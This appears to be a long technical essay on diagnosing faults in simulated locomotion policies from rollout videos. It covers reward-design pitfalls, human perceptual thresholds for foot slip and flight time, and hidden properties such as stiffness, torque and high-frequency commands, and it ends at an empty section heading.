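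A separate measure of foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target during training because exploration noise in the ankle was tipping the foot onto its toe. A viewer would have seen in one deterministic rollout that the foot never lifted. Seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration had failed to fix this. The target motion was the cause. It put the body's center of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so no policy could have held the pose. After Bora corrected the lean of the supporting leg, replaying the target motion was enough to keep the foot off the ground.

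Slow drift is easy to miss unless the floor has marks. Bora's humanoid drifted forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. The reward for following a commanded speed was exp(−error²/0.5²), which is almost flat near zero error. A drift of 0.2 metres per second still earned exp(−0.04/0.25) = 0.85 of the maximum, so a slight gain in balance could outweigh the loss. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to 0.01–0.04 metres per second.

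### The last second

On the final pass, the viewer finds out whether the clip ends because the body fell, the episode reached its time limit, or the recorder stopped. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Hopper that received its remaining time as an input. It learned to gain distance by leaping forward just before the end and falling, which they call a "photo finish". The dive is sensible if the task ends there, but it is a fault if the hopper is supposed to keep going. A clip that stops at the time limit may show the impressive last jump but not the fall.

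Running the policy past its usual time limit exposes the problem. Pardo and colleagues also trained a Hopper with a method that treats the time limit as an interruption and estimates the reward that would have followed. Although its training episodes lasted only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

A policy that receives no information about time has no direct way to plan such a dive, so a fall at the end of its clip is more likely to be an ordinary failure. Clips that all end very early may show a different fault. Irpan repeats a colleague's story of an agent that had to cross a room and learned to leave the permitted area at once, because most of the rewards available to it were negative and leaving carried no penalty. Irpan had not seen a video of it, but anyone can check for this fault by adding up the rewards before the exit.

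### Visible faults and their likely causes

| What the viewer sees | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Body travels on its back, hips or knees | Missing termination rule; training stuck in a poor strategy | Compare its return with an upright runner's |
| Body stands still | Survival bonus too large | Distance travelled |
| Body falls forward or leaves at once | Survival bonus too small; mostly negative rewards | Sum of rewards before the end |
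| Object moves before anything touches it | Simulator fault | Contact forces; a second simulator |
| Joint stays at one extreme | No reward term for that joint | Joint angle against its limits |
| Arms thrash or limbs jerk | Exploration noise; weak penalties; excess torque | Deterministic rollout, then lower torque limits |
| One leg limps | Off-center target; chance in training; uneven body model | Mirror the task; compare seeds |
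| Feet tap rapidly | No charge for energy | Energy per metre |
| Planted foot slides | No slip penalty; wrong friction or contact points | Foot speed during contact |
| Foot never lifts | Impossible target motion; averaged error | Force under the foot; center of mass in the target pose |
| Body creeps when told to stand | Speed reward too flat near zero | Speed under a zero command |
| Body leaps and falls at the end | Policy trained to finish at the time limit | A longer episode |

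### From "this gait looks wrong" to "this policy is not competent"

People often move straight from a strange gait to a verdict on the policy. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The gait is very different from the way a person or animal of similar build would move.
2. People and animals move in ways that save energy, so a very different gait probably wastes effort or uses forces that a real body could not produce.
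3. A policy that moves in this way will not do its task reliably.

A viewer can judge the first premise from the clip if a similar animal exists. Experiments by Fu and colleagues support the second. Their reward combined a term for walking straight at a set speed, a survival bonus, and a penalty of 0.04 times the power used by the motors (torque times joint speed, summed over 12 joints). The reward did not describe a gait, but the policies learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9, and bounce, in a gait similar to a gallop, at 1.5. In simulation, the learned walk used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller with preset footfalls, and the trot used about half as much, but the bounce used only 3% less.

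They also compared the real robot with animals through the Froude number, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravity and h is hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values for walking, trotting and bouncing were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 reported for sheep. The match was looser for horses and dogs, which trot at 0.61 and 0.50.

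These results make it reasonable to suspect wasted energy when a four-legged robot moves unlike any four-legged animal. But when Fu and colleagues kept the energy penalty and trained on perfectly flat ground, every run ended in an unnatural, unstable gait. A strange gait can therefore come from the training terrain even when the reward penalizes energy use. In that experiment, the strange gait was still a useful warning of instability, but not of a missing energy penalty.

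The second premise is weaker for bodies that differ from an animal's. Booth and Ivanov note that a humanoid model does not reproduce every human bone and joint, so its best way of moving may not look realistic. The TARS robot is an extreme case. Sripada and Warrier designed its walk for 0.18 metres per second, but measured about 0.51 when the real machine rolled on its four legs like a spoked wheel. No animal moves like that, but the rolling was fast and efficient on a flat floor.

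Whether the third premise holds depends on the task, because a strange gait can work on fairly even ground and fail on rougher ground. In simulation, the rolling gait stayed stable on ground that varied by up to 1 centimetre either way, succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres, and failed beyond that. Policies trained on uneven ground from the start always learned to walk. Bora's twisted humanoid fell less often than the corrected one, although that comparison comes from a single training seed.

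The argument works best when the body is built like an animal's and the policy will run on a real robot. Tapping feet, thrashing arms and a wrists-only grip all failed or proved unusable on real robots. For a character that will stay in its simulator, excess torque may not interfere with the task. In either case, a strange gait is a good reason to count falls and measure effort, and those measurements should decide whether it is a fault.

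### Natural movement without reliability

A natural gait does not prove that a policy is competent, either. Motion-capture imitation rewards a policy for matching recorded human poses, so it can produce a convincing gait whether or not the policy is reliable. Still, a convincing gait and reliability often occur together. The characters in the Robohub article looked almost exactly like their recordings and also recovered from substantial pushes.

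In tests of humanoids that follow human motions, *MimicX* (2026) reports that its own method completed eleven of twelve motions and an earlier method completed ten. A third system completed 60 of 72 runs. *ResMimic* describes a policy that at first focused on following a recorded human motion towards an object and knocked the object over. The recording contained errors, such as the hand passing through the object. The policy then learned in training to back away instead of trying to pick the object up.

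*Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports a failure rate that no single clip could show. Its policy, built on imitated motion, switched between standing, walking and running as the commanded speed changed. It fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated 30-second rollouts, or 2.1%. A random 30-second clip would show no fall about 98% of the time, yet the rate is roughly one fall every 24 minutes, or about 20 in an eight-hour shift. On courses with sharp turns, 4.2% of rollouts ended in a fall. The policy's speed also differed from the command by a typical 0.46 metres per second, which viewers cannot notice unless the video displays the command.

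*Retargeting Matters* (2025) tested the reliability of imitation policies by running each one 100 times in the ordinary simulator, 4,096 times with randomized conditions, and 100 times in a second simulator with the same software that controls the real robot. Each rollout lasted until the robot fell or the recorded motion ended.

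## What viewers miss at normal playback speed

Anyone can see that a body is travelling on its back, but a foot that leaves the floor for a fiftieth of a second is hard to see, even for someone looking for it. Psychologists, animation researchers and sports scientists have measured the thresholds at which people notice several kinds of fault. They studied human athletes, animated characters and a soccer match rather than learned policies, so their numbers are only a rough guide to what people miss in rollout videos.

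### Recognizing a walker from a dozen dots

People can recognize human movement from very little information. In 1973, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson put reflective tape on a person's main joints and filmed the person walking, running and dancing in darkness, so that viewers saw only the tape (Hanover College). *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998) reviews the research that followed. Ten to twelve moving dots gave a compelling impression of a person, although viewers did not recognize a still picture of such dots as human. From the moving dots, viewers could also recognize their friends, and they could tell men from women after about two step cycles, or 1.6 to 2.7 seconds.

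The same ability leads viewers to accept crude imitations. One researcher computed the dots from a simple mathematical model of walking, and viewers readily took them for human walkers. So an immediate impression that a simulated body is walking is weak evidence about the details of its walk.

### How researchers measure a detection threshold

A detection threshold is the smallest size at which viewers notice a fault, by a stated criterion. To find it, an experimenter can prepare clips that differ only in the size of one fault, show them many times in mixed order, and ask a question with two possible answers, such as "too fast or too slow?". The experimenter then plots the share of "too fast" answers against the true speed and fits an S-shaped psychometric curve. The speed at which the answers split evenly is the one that looks normal. The *just-noticeable difference* is the increase from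 that speed needed to raise the share of "too fast" answers to a chosen level, often 75%.

The criterion matters because guessing gets half of these two-choice answers right. If a viewer sees the fault in a share s of the trials and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is s + (1 − s)/2. At 75% correct, s is 50%, and at 80% correct it is 60%. A viewer can therefore miss a fault exactly at the threshold in about half of the trials, and may occasionally see a smaller one.

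In a faster method, a program shrinks the fault after correct answers and enlarges it after wrong ones until its size settles near the criterion. Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne used this method in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion* to find how far the segments of an animated arm could stretch or shrink before viewers noticed.

Asking people whether they see anything wrong is closer to what a trainer does when watching a rollout. But the answers depend on how readily each viewer reports a fault. For example, a viewer who calls every clip faulty will be right about every clip that has a fault.

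### Solid bodies and stick figures

Hodgins and colleagues allowed for this by including pairs of clips that didn't differ. They showed students pairs of four-second clips of a simulated human runner and asked whether the two motions were the same or different. Each student judged 20 pairs with a stick figure and 20 with a solid, human-shaped body, and half of the pairs in each set differed. Each of three groups of 24 to 26 students judged one kind of change: extra twisting of the torso, extra arm swing, or an added wobble of up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) at the waist, shoulders and neck.

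They gave each student a sensitivity score for each body:

sensitivity = ½ × [ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F))]

H is the share of differing pairs that the student correctly called different, and F is the share of identical pairs that the student wrongly called different. If a student says "different" equally often for both kinds of pair, the two terms cancel and the score is zero. A student who detects 8 of 10 differences and wrongly calls 2 of 10 identical pairs different scores ½ × (1.39 + 1.39) = 1.39. For a student who favors neither answer, a score of 1 corresponds to 73% correct.

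Students scored higher with the solid body than with the stick figure, by an average of 0.43 for torso twist, 0.41 for arm swing and 0.74 for the wobble. With gains of that size, a student who got 73% right with the stick figure would get about 81%, 80% and 85% right with the solid body. Students judged their own performance poorly, and several felt certain they had done better with the stick figure when they had done worse.

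Hodgins and colleagues warn that stick figures might be better for other kinds of change. Familiarity also seems to matter. When the three researchers took the tests themselves, they answered nearly every question correctly with either body.

Many simulated bodies consist of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, but the experiment did not include such a body. Capsules have volume, so a near leg hides a far leg as it would on a real person. That probably helps, because viewers in an earlier experiment did worse with dots that never disappeared behind the body. But a plain capsule looks the same however far it turns about its long axis, so a viewer can see a thigh twist only through the movement of the shin and foot. Capsule bodies would probably fall somewhere between the stick figure and the detailed one. A stripe painted along each simulated limb would make twisting visible, much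 as the markings on crash-test dummies show the center of mass of each body part.

The result also affects comparisons between policies. If one policy moves a capsule body and another moves a detailed human model, the first may look cleaner only because viewers can see fewer of its faults. Rendering both on the same body removes that problem.

Camera movement can also make motion look jerky. Hodgins and colleagues noticed, without testing it formally, that their runner looked jerky when the camera copied every small acceleration of the runner's center of mass, and more natural when the camera moved at a constant speed. A trainer who sees jerkiness through a following camera should look again from a fixed one.

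### Jumps and throws

Viewers notice some errors in mid-air motion more readily than others of the same size. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded human jumps and found that people detected horizontal velocity errors more easily than vertical ones, and extra acceleration more easily than extra deceleration. If rollouts follow the same pattern, viewers are more likely to miss a simulator fault that slows a body in mid-air than one that speeds it up.

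That pattern does not hold for every object in flight. Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues showed viewers a virtual person throwing a tennis ball and changed the speed at which the ball left the hand (*Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*). Viewers tolerated large increases in speed but were less tolerant of decreases, particularly in underarm throws. When a ramp launched the ball instead, they tolerated decreases more than increases. Viewers apparently judge the ball partly by what launched it, so it is hard to predict what they would notice about a ball thrown by a robot.

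Vicovaro and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which viewers were insensitive to even significant changes in angular momentum during human jumps and other airborne movements. Angular momentum depends on how fast a body rotates and how its mass is spread out. If air resistance is negligible, it cannot change while the body is in the air. A somersault that speeds up while the body holds the same pose is therefore physically impossible, but it may look natural.

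### Sliding feet

Viewers notice footskate even when it is fairly small. Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan (2011), in *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup*, found that people could perceive slides of less than 21 millimetres in most conditions. Viewers always preferred clips with the sliding corrected, however large the correction.

How well viewers notice foot sliding depends on the surroundings. Hoyet (2022), in *Towards Perception-based Character Animation*, writes that viewers in this experiment were especially good at noticing slides when cues in the environment highlighted them. Hodgins and colleagues suggest that shadows and a textured floor help viewers judge how the feet move over the ground. Both are usually simple settings in a renderer, and without them viewers have little more than a plain grey floor to judge a foot's movement against.

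According to *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters*, simple camera motion may raise the threshold at which viewers notice foot slipping, so game developers could use it to mask slipping. A trainer who wants to find slipping would do better with a fixed camera aimed at one stretch of floor than with a camera that travels alongside the body.

Automatic checks can be less strict than viewers. *UniMate* (2026), which describes a system for animating many kinds of skeleton, counts a frame as skating when a foot near the ground moves more than 2.5% of the height of the skeleton's root, a point near the pelvis. This corresponds to the 2.5-centimetre limit earlier researchers used for human figures. A 2-centimetre slide on a human-sized body would fall below this limit, but many of Pražák's viewers would probably have noticed it, so a score of zero doesn't rule out sliding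 that people can see.

### Brief losses of contact

Under the rules of racewalking, an athlete must have no *visible* loss of contact with the ground. *Assessment of IAAF racewalk judges' ability to detect legal and non-legal technique* (Hanley, Tucker and Bissas, 2019) tested how long a loss of contact has to last before viewers report it.

Researchers filmed 20 racewalkers on an indoor track with a panning camera at 50 frames a second. The athletes crossed three force plates, which measured the force on the ground 1,000 times a second. The researchers used those measurements to calculate flight time, the time between one foot leaving the ground and the other landing, and found that every athlete had some.

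Then 85 people judged the clips online (83 in the paper's abstract). Sixty-three had judging qualifications, including 13 at the level required for the Olympic Games, and 22 had none. Each clip repeated until the viewer answered, but nobody could pause or slow it. This is close to how a trainer watches a rollout at normal speed, except that these viewers knew which two faults to look for.

Fewer than 12.5% of viewers reported seeing a race walker's flight phase when it lasted less than 33 milliseconds. Between 40 and 45 milliseconds, usually no more than 37.5% reported it, and at 60 milliseconds or longer, more than 85% did. The 12.5% and 37.5% thresholds correspond to one and three judges out of eight, because three judges can disqualify an athlete in race walking.

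Hanley and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, with the flight time t in seconds:

share of viewers who report it (%) = 13.0 − 1,253t + 36,315t²

The curve gives 2.5% for a flight of 20 milliseconds and about 30% for one of 45 milliseconds. It explains three quarters of the variation between clips but fits poorly at the extremes. At 60 milliseconds it gives 69%, well below the actual share, and for a walker who never leaves the ground it gives 13%, more than at 20 milliseconds. Every clip in the experiment included a flight, so that last figure could not be checked.

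Qualifications made little difference to most of these results. The clearest exception was an athlete with a flight time of about 55 milliseconds. Nearly half of the top-level judges and 60% of the next level reported this athlete, compared with 18% to 32% of everyone else. Qualifications mattered much more for the other rule, which requires a straight knee. Among top-level judges, the correlation between an athlete's knee angle and the share of judges who called the knee bent was 0.79. Among viewers without qualifications, it was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

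Practice therefore seems to help people judge postures more than it helps them see very short events. It may also help animators judge the overall path of a body. According to *The Last Mile to Production Readiness* (2026), a paper on cleaning up motion captured from video, expert animators easily recognize an overly smooth path as poor work.

An obvious fault can also distract viewers from another. The athlete with the longest flight time, 68 milliseconds, also had bent knees, but relatively few viewers reported this second fault. Hanley and colleagues think the judges spotted the flight so readily that they did not concern themselves with anything else. The judges could have had a practical reason for this, since a judge can give an athlete only one red card.

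Viewers took longest to decide when the flight time was about 46 milliseconds. They spent around 40 seconds on those clips, enough to watch them three or four times. If someone keeps replaying a rollout and still can't tell whether the feet leave the floor, its flight time is probably close to the threshold too, and more replays at the same speed may not settle it.

### Attention and playback speed

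People can miss a change that affects the whole picture if they are thinking about something else. de'Sperati and Baud Bovy (2017), in *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, showed 125 students about ten minutes of a match. Twenty-five saw it at normal speed, and the other 100 saw it 4% or 12% too slow or too fast. Afterwards the students had to say whether they had noticed anything strange, first in general and then in the color, shape or motion. None of those who watched an altered version mentioned the speed. When a question was explicitly about speed, only 15% of the answers were correct, no better than chance.

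The students' just-noticeable difference in speed during this casual viewing was 17.6%. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 73%) because it lies beyond the largest change they saw. In a second experiment, 100 students each judged 56 short segments and knew they were judging speed. Their just-noticeable difference was 8.8%, with a much narrower interval of 8.1% to 9.4%. Knowledge of soccer made no detectable difference.

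A wrong playback speed also changes the apparent physics. If a video plays at k times its true speed, every speed in it looks k times too high and every acceleration k² times too high. At 12% too fast, k is 1.12 and k² is about 1.25, so a jumping body comes down as if gravity were 25% stronger. Errors of about this size can arise by accident. With one image per control step, Gymnasium's Humanoid produces 66.7 images per simulated second, so a video that plays 60 of them a second runs 10% too slow. That is close to the smallest error an attentive viewer of the soccer match could notice. A casual viewer would probably miss it, and would probably also miss a demonstration deliberately sped up by the same amount.

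De'Sperati and Baud Bovy caution that their results apply to one kind of video. They think people might be more sensitive to speed in close-ups of human movement, in which case the figures would underestimate how well viewers judge speed in a clip of a single humanoid. But a viewer who has never seen a particular robot move has no memory of its normal speed for comparison.

Harrison and colleagues measured the effect of attention more directly. Their animated arm had two segments, and viewers had to detect a change in length while the hand moved around a circle. When viewers gave the arm their full attention and knew what sort of change to expect, the threshold was 2.7%. It rose to 5.6% when the changes came in an unpredictable mixture. When viewers also had to count how often the hand reversed direction, it was 10.5%. The threshold reached 23.3% when the arm shrank slowly while viewers counted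 the reversals of a separate small object.

Simulated limbs normally keep their length, so trainers rarely have to look for length changes. But a trainer waiting to see whether the robot falls is distracted, much as the people counting reversals were. This is another reason to watch a clip in separate passes. Harrison and colleagues also found that the threshold for noticing a length change rose as the change took longer, across durations from 50 milliseconds to 4 seconds. A slow change gives a weaker signal of motion and attracts less attention.

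### A 20-millisecond flight and a 10-millimetre slip

Suppose a human-sized simulated body walks ten metres in eight seconds, taking 16 steps. On every step, both feet leave the floor for 20 milliseconds and the planted foot slides back 10 millimetres. The trainer has one video at 30 frames a second.

The curve from the racewalking study gives a 2.5% chance that a viewer will report a 20-millisecond flight. The chance may be even lower here because some flights fall between frames. At 50 frames a second, the frames are 20 milliseconds apart, so the original video would show such a flight in one frame. At 30 frames a second, each flight has only a 60% chance of coinciding with a frame, so about ten of the 16 flights appear in the video, for a single frame each, and the other six or so do not appear.

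The 10-millimetre slip is harder to classify. Pražák and colleagues reported that people noticed slides smaller than 21 millimetres, so this one could be on either side of the threshold. Whether a viewer sees it probably depends on the recording conditions. With Isaac Lab's default camera, about 13 metres away, the foot moves by less than one pixel. From 3 metres away it moves by nearly four, which a viewer might notice on a patterned floor if the camera stays still. The body's progress isn't a useful clue, because all 16 slips add up to 16 centimetres, or 1.6% of the distance, and people looking for speed changes in the soccer video needed a change of about 9%.

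Recording more rollouts would help little, because this body has both faults on every step, and they are equally small in every clip.

### What quarter speed and frame stepping recover

At quarter speed, a 20-millisecond flight lasts 80 milliseconds on the screen. That is longer than the 60 milliseconds at which more than 85% of viewers noticed a flight in the racewalking videos. Those viewers watched at normal speed, so the comparison assumes that noticing a flight depends on how long it lasts on the screen.

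The benefit also depends on how the trainer makes the slow-motion video. Slowing a finished 30-frame-per-second video to quarter speed adds no information. Each frame stays on the screen for 133 milliseconds, and the flights that fell between frames are still missing. To capture those flights, the trainer has to render the rollout at 120 frames per simulated second and play it at 30, so that each flight fills two or three frames.

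Frame stepping, which means moving through the video one image at a time, lets the viewer count those frames. If the images are T milliseconds apart and k consecutive images show both feet in the air, the flight lasted between (k − 1)T and (k + 1)T milliseconds. This is what the count can establish for the 20-millisecond flight:

| Images per simulated second | Time between images | Images showing the flight | Flight times consistent with that count |
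|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.3 ms | 0 or 1 | Up to 33 ms, or up to 67 ms |
| 50 | 20 ms | 1 | Up to 40 ms |
| 120 | 8.3 ms | 2 or 3 | 8 to 25 ms, or 17 to 33 ms |
| 500 (every 2 ms physics step) | 2 ms | 10 | 18 to 22 ms |

If a trainer finds only one airborne frame in a video shot at 30 frames per second, they can't tell whether almost nobody or almost everybody would notice the flight. If they find only one at 120 frames per second, they can at least rule out a flight of 60 milliseconds or longer.

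Even the right frame may be hard to read. A body that takes off and lands at the same height rises by gt²/8 during a flight of t seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity. In a 20-millisecond flight it rises half a millimetre, or about a fifth of a pixel from 3 metres away. The gap under the feet can be larger only if the legs move. A foot that barely clears the floor will look planted in every frame, so the trainer has to check the simulator's record of contact forces.

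Slow motion is less useful for the slip and may even make it harder to see. If a foot slides 10 millimetres during half a second on the ground, it moves about a quarter of a pixel per frame over 15 frames at normal speed, seen from 3 metres away. At quarter speed, the same slide takes two seconds. Viewers in Harrison's experiment found slow changes harder to detect, although they were watching a limb change length and had another task to do.

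A better method is to find the first and last frames in which the whole foot is on the floor and switch back and forth between them. The foot then jumps almost four pixels at once. This works only with a fixed camera, because a moving camera also shifts the floor in the image. The viewer should compare the same point on the sole each time, because a foot that rolls from heel to toe changes its outline without slipping.

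A trainer can judge the overall impression at normal speed first and then look for contact faults in slow motion. Quarter speed is no use for judging naturalness because it makes gravity look sixteen times weaker, so even a perfect human jump seems to float.

### Robots and nonhuman bodies

Most of these thresholds come from human figures, and people are probably less sensitive to faults in bodies that look less human. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) put the same airborne motions on three types of character. Viewers responded similarly to changes in the type and size of the error on all three, but they were more sensitive to some errors on the more human-like characters. On this evidence, a person watching a four-legged robot or a machine with wheels for feet is likely to miss somewhat more than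 the human thresholds suggest. The ramp experiment is a reason for caution, because its less human launcher made viewers *more* sensitive to balls that left too fast.

The limit on brief events is the finding most likely to carry over to rollout videos. Hanley and colleagues attribute it to the human visual system, and qualified judges did little better than other viewers with the shortest flights. Results that depend on familiarity are less likely to carry over, because almost everyone has watched people walk for decades, but few have watched a six-legged robot for more than a few minutes. A trainer who has spent months with one robot may know its movements as well as Hodgins and colleagues knew their runner, but a reader who sees one published clip won't.

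Formulas fitted to human ratings have similar limits. In *Quality assessment of 3D human animation*, Rekik, Wuhrer and colleagues (2025) distorted recordings of people walking and playing hopscotch, adding faults such as sliding feet, floating feet and jerky motion at five strengths. They asked 24 people to score the results, and a simple linear formula predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.9. That is a close match, but the recordings included no robots or animals.

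The thresholds also depend on body size. *UniMate* scales its footskate limit with body height, so a robot whose root is 30 centimetres above the ground gets a limit of 7.5 millimetres instead of 25. This scaling is a convention for a computer program and wasn't derived from what viewers notice on small robots, but it is sensible, because a 10-millimetre slip looks like more than 3 centimetres when the camera is close enough to make the robot look as large as a person.

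If two bodies of similar shape use the same gait at the same Froude number, as animals tend to, the time per step grows with the square root of leg length. A robot with legs a quarter as long as a person's would therefore take each step in about half the time. A loss of contact that takes up 8% of a half-second human step lasts 40 milliseconds, and up to about three in eight judges would report it. The same 8% of the robot's step lasts 20 milliseconds, which almost nobody would see. Moving the camera closer makes a small robot's slips easier to notice, but only slow motion makes them last longer on screen.

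## Faults the picture does not contain

Slow motion and a close camera help viewers spot small or brief faults, but not faults that are invisible on video. Video shows where the parts of the body are and how they move. It doesn't show how hard a motor is working, how firmly a foot presses on the floor, how the body would react to a touch, or what information the policy receives. Two policies can differ in all of these and still produce the same video.

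### Why positions do not determine forces

A viewer can work out some forces from movement. By Newton's second law, the total vertical force on the feet is m(g + a), where m is the body's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and a is the upward acceleration of the center of mass. *PhyMotion* (2026), a method for scoring AI-generated videos of people, estimates the force on the ground this way, assuming a body mass of 70 kilograms.

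Small errors in position have a large effect on such estimates. To calculate an acceleration from video, the viewer needs three successive positions:

a = (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / T²

where T is the time between frames. If each position is wrong by up to 1 millimetre, the acceleration can be wrong by up to 4 millimetres divided by T². At 30 frames a second that is 3.6 m/s², or 252 newtons for a 70-kilogram body, more than a third of its weight. A higher frame rate makes this worse. At 120 frames a second, the same millimetre can produce an error 16 times as large.

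Even exact body positions in every frame would not reveal a short impact. A foot striking the floor with a force of 6,000 newtons for 6 milliseconds would change the body's speed by the same amount as a steady push of 1,080 newtons over the 33.3 milliseconds between two frames.

When both feet are on the ground, even the exact total force doesn't determine the force on each foot. A 70-kilogram body standing still with its legs apart presses on the floor with 687 newtons. Its legs may also push sideways against each other through the floor, with 10 newtons or 200. These sideways forces cancel, so the body stays still and the picture doesn't change. But if the hips are 0.9 metres above the floor, a 200-newton push puts about 180 newton-metres of torque on each hip, which could overload a motor.

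A rollout video also doesn't show the policy's inputs. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) reports that most of its imitation-learning experiments gave simulated robots the exact positions of objects from the simulator, while others used images from two cameras. A video of a successful rollout could look the same either way. A real robot has no simulator to read from, so a policy that needs exact positions will fail on it unless some other system supplies them. The trainer can read the list of inputs in a minute. To find out whether the policy relies on a doubtful input, the trainer can hold that input constant and run the policy again from the same starting state.

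### Too stiff, too strong, too smart

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Too Stiff, Too Strong, Too Smart*, proposed three ways to measure the naturalness of simulated characters "beyond their visual appearance". They measured stiffness, because it should influence how a character responds to a push. They compared the character's joint torques with two baselines for human strength. And they measured variability, to reveal policies that repeat a movement with unnatural precision. They used these measures to compare state-of-the-art systems in what they call a preliminary study, and proposed simple changes that make policies more realistic in all three respects.

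Excess strength can look like skill in a rollout video. According to *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion* (2020), a simulated biped without torque limits can withstand arbitrarily strong disturbances by responding with unrealistic speed and force. A viewer who sees it recover from a hard shove might credit the policy with good balance, when the recovery is really due to the missing torque limits.

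A long video contains some evidence about variability, but people are unlikely to notice it. A person's steps differ slightly even at a constant speed, while a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator can settle into a cycle that repeats almost exactly. The trainer can measure the variation by cutting the recorded joint angles into strides, lining the strides up at the moment a foot lands, and calculating the standard deviation of each angle at each point in the stride. A standard deviation near zero means that the strides are nearly identical. The policy has to run in its deterministic setting, because exploration noise would add variation unrelated to how people move. Near-exact repetition counts against a claim that the motion is natural, but it would probably be desirable in a factory robot.

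### How a soft actuator can behave stiffly

Stiffness is the force with which something resists being moved, divided by the distance it has moved. *Deep Compliant Control* (Lee, Chang and Lee, 2022) applies this definition to a whole simulated character. If a 20-newton push moves the character's hand 4 centimetres, the stiffness at the hand is 20 / 0.04 = 500 newtons per metre.

It is tempting to read the stiffness off the motor settings. Many policies output a target angle for each joint instead of a torque, and a simple controller then calculates the torque:

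torque = kₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The first gain, kₚ, acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second, k_d, damps the movement. If the targets stayed fixed, kₚ and the pose would determine how the body gives way when pushed. But the policy senses the displacement and can move the targets. If a joint with a kₚ of 20 N·m per radian is pushed 0.1 radians away from a fixed target, the spring resists with 2 N·m. If the policy responds by moving the target 0.4 radians in the opposite direction, the gap becomes 0.5 radians and the spring resists with 10 N·m, so the joint is five times as stiff with the same gain.

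Lee and colleagues made their character softer by moving the targets with the push. Their formula multiplies the character's stiffness by 1 − α, where α is the chosen level of compliance. They set α between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the size of the force. An α of 1 would make the character infinitely flexible and remove all control over it. They did not change kₚ because lowering it made the character worse at imitating recorded motion.

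Bronars and colleagues tested how far the two kinds of stiffness can come apart. They trained one policy with low gains to hold a pose while random forces pushed it, and the reward dropped sharply if it strayed. They trained another with high gains, a more forgiving reward and a penalty for abrupt changes in its commands. Then they applied a random force F to the end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm, recorded the steady displacement Δx, and calculated the effective stiffness:

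K = |F| / |Δx|

The low-gain policy had 32 times lower actuator stiffness but about 5 times higher effective stiffness. Comparing the two policies by their gains alone would therefore misjudge their relative stiffness by a factor of about 160. A video without pushes would not show which arm was stiffer either, because both arms would be holding still.

How stiff an arm seems also depends on the direction of the push. In *Deep Compliant Control*, the character's hand is stiff against a force along the arm and moderately compliant in other directions, so a single push could make a soft arm seem rigid. A walking body has no resting position from which to measure displacement, so the trainer can run the policy twice from the same state, with and without the push, and compare the hand's position at the same moments.

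This test matters most for policies that imitate recorded motion. *SoftMimic* (2025), a paper on teaching humanoids to yield to outside forces, notes that a stiff policy is often a strong local optimum. Yielding moves the body away from the recorded motion, which usually lowers the reward. So a policy can copy a person's walk very closely and still keep the robot rigid when somebody takes its hand.

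### Commands that change too quickly to see

A policy can also send its motors commands that jump back and forth while the body seems to move smoothly, because the body's inertia hides the jumps. The movement produced by an oscillating torque shrinks with the square of the torque's frequency, so a torque at 12 cycles a second moves a free limb only 1/144 as far as an equally strong one at 1 cycle a second. For a leg with roughly human proportions (a moment of inertia of 3 kg·m² about the hip), a torque of 20 N·m in each direction at 12 cycles a second rotates the hip by about 0.07 degrees and moves the foot by about a millimetre. On video from a camera 3 metres away, the foot moves less than half a pixel either way.

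In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) measured this problem and proposed a remedy. Their simulated humanoid imitated recorded walking, a backflip and a table tennis footwork drill. They calculated the share of the commands' energy above 10 cycles a second, because people can control their movements only up to about that frequency. They also calculated motion jerk, which describes how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes, relative to their peak speed. The table gives averages over three training seeds.

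| Motion | Command energy above 10 Hz, no smoothing | With their method | Motion jerk, no smoothing | With their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.8% | 0.9% | 134.2 | 115.6 |
| Backflip | 26.6% | 8.7% | 168.5 | 140.8 |
| Footwork drill | 27.1% | 1.3% | 178.1 | 116.6 |

For walking, the high-frequency share fell by 90%, but jerk in the movement fell by only 14%. A viewer sees the movement, so most of the improvement would not be visible. Jerk fell more for the footwork drill, by 35%, and there a viewer might see the feet chatter on the ground.

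The penalty uses the *action Jacobian*, a table of how much each command changes when each sensed quantity changes slightly. If a joint's command changes by 5 radians for every radian of change in a sensed angle, a sensor error of 0.01 radians shifts the command by 0.05 radians. Such errors occur all the time on a real robot but never in a simulator without sensor noise. Xie, Karol and Hodgins warn that noise and imperfect motors amplify the rapid signals "until they are visible". The simulated clip may therefore look clean, and the tremor may first appear on expensive hardware.

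The usual remedy is to subtract reward whenever the command changes between control steps. With a heavy penalty, the humanoid walked smoothly but failed to learn the backflip. The new method learned all three motions with the same setting. It was least effective on the backflip, perhaps because its penalty restricts how commands respond to the body's state but not how they change over time.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

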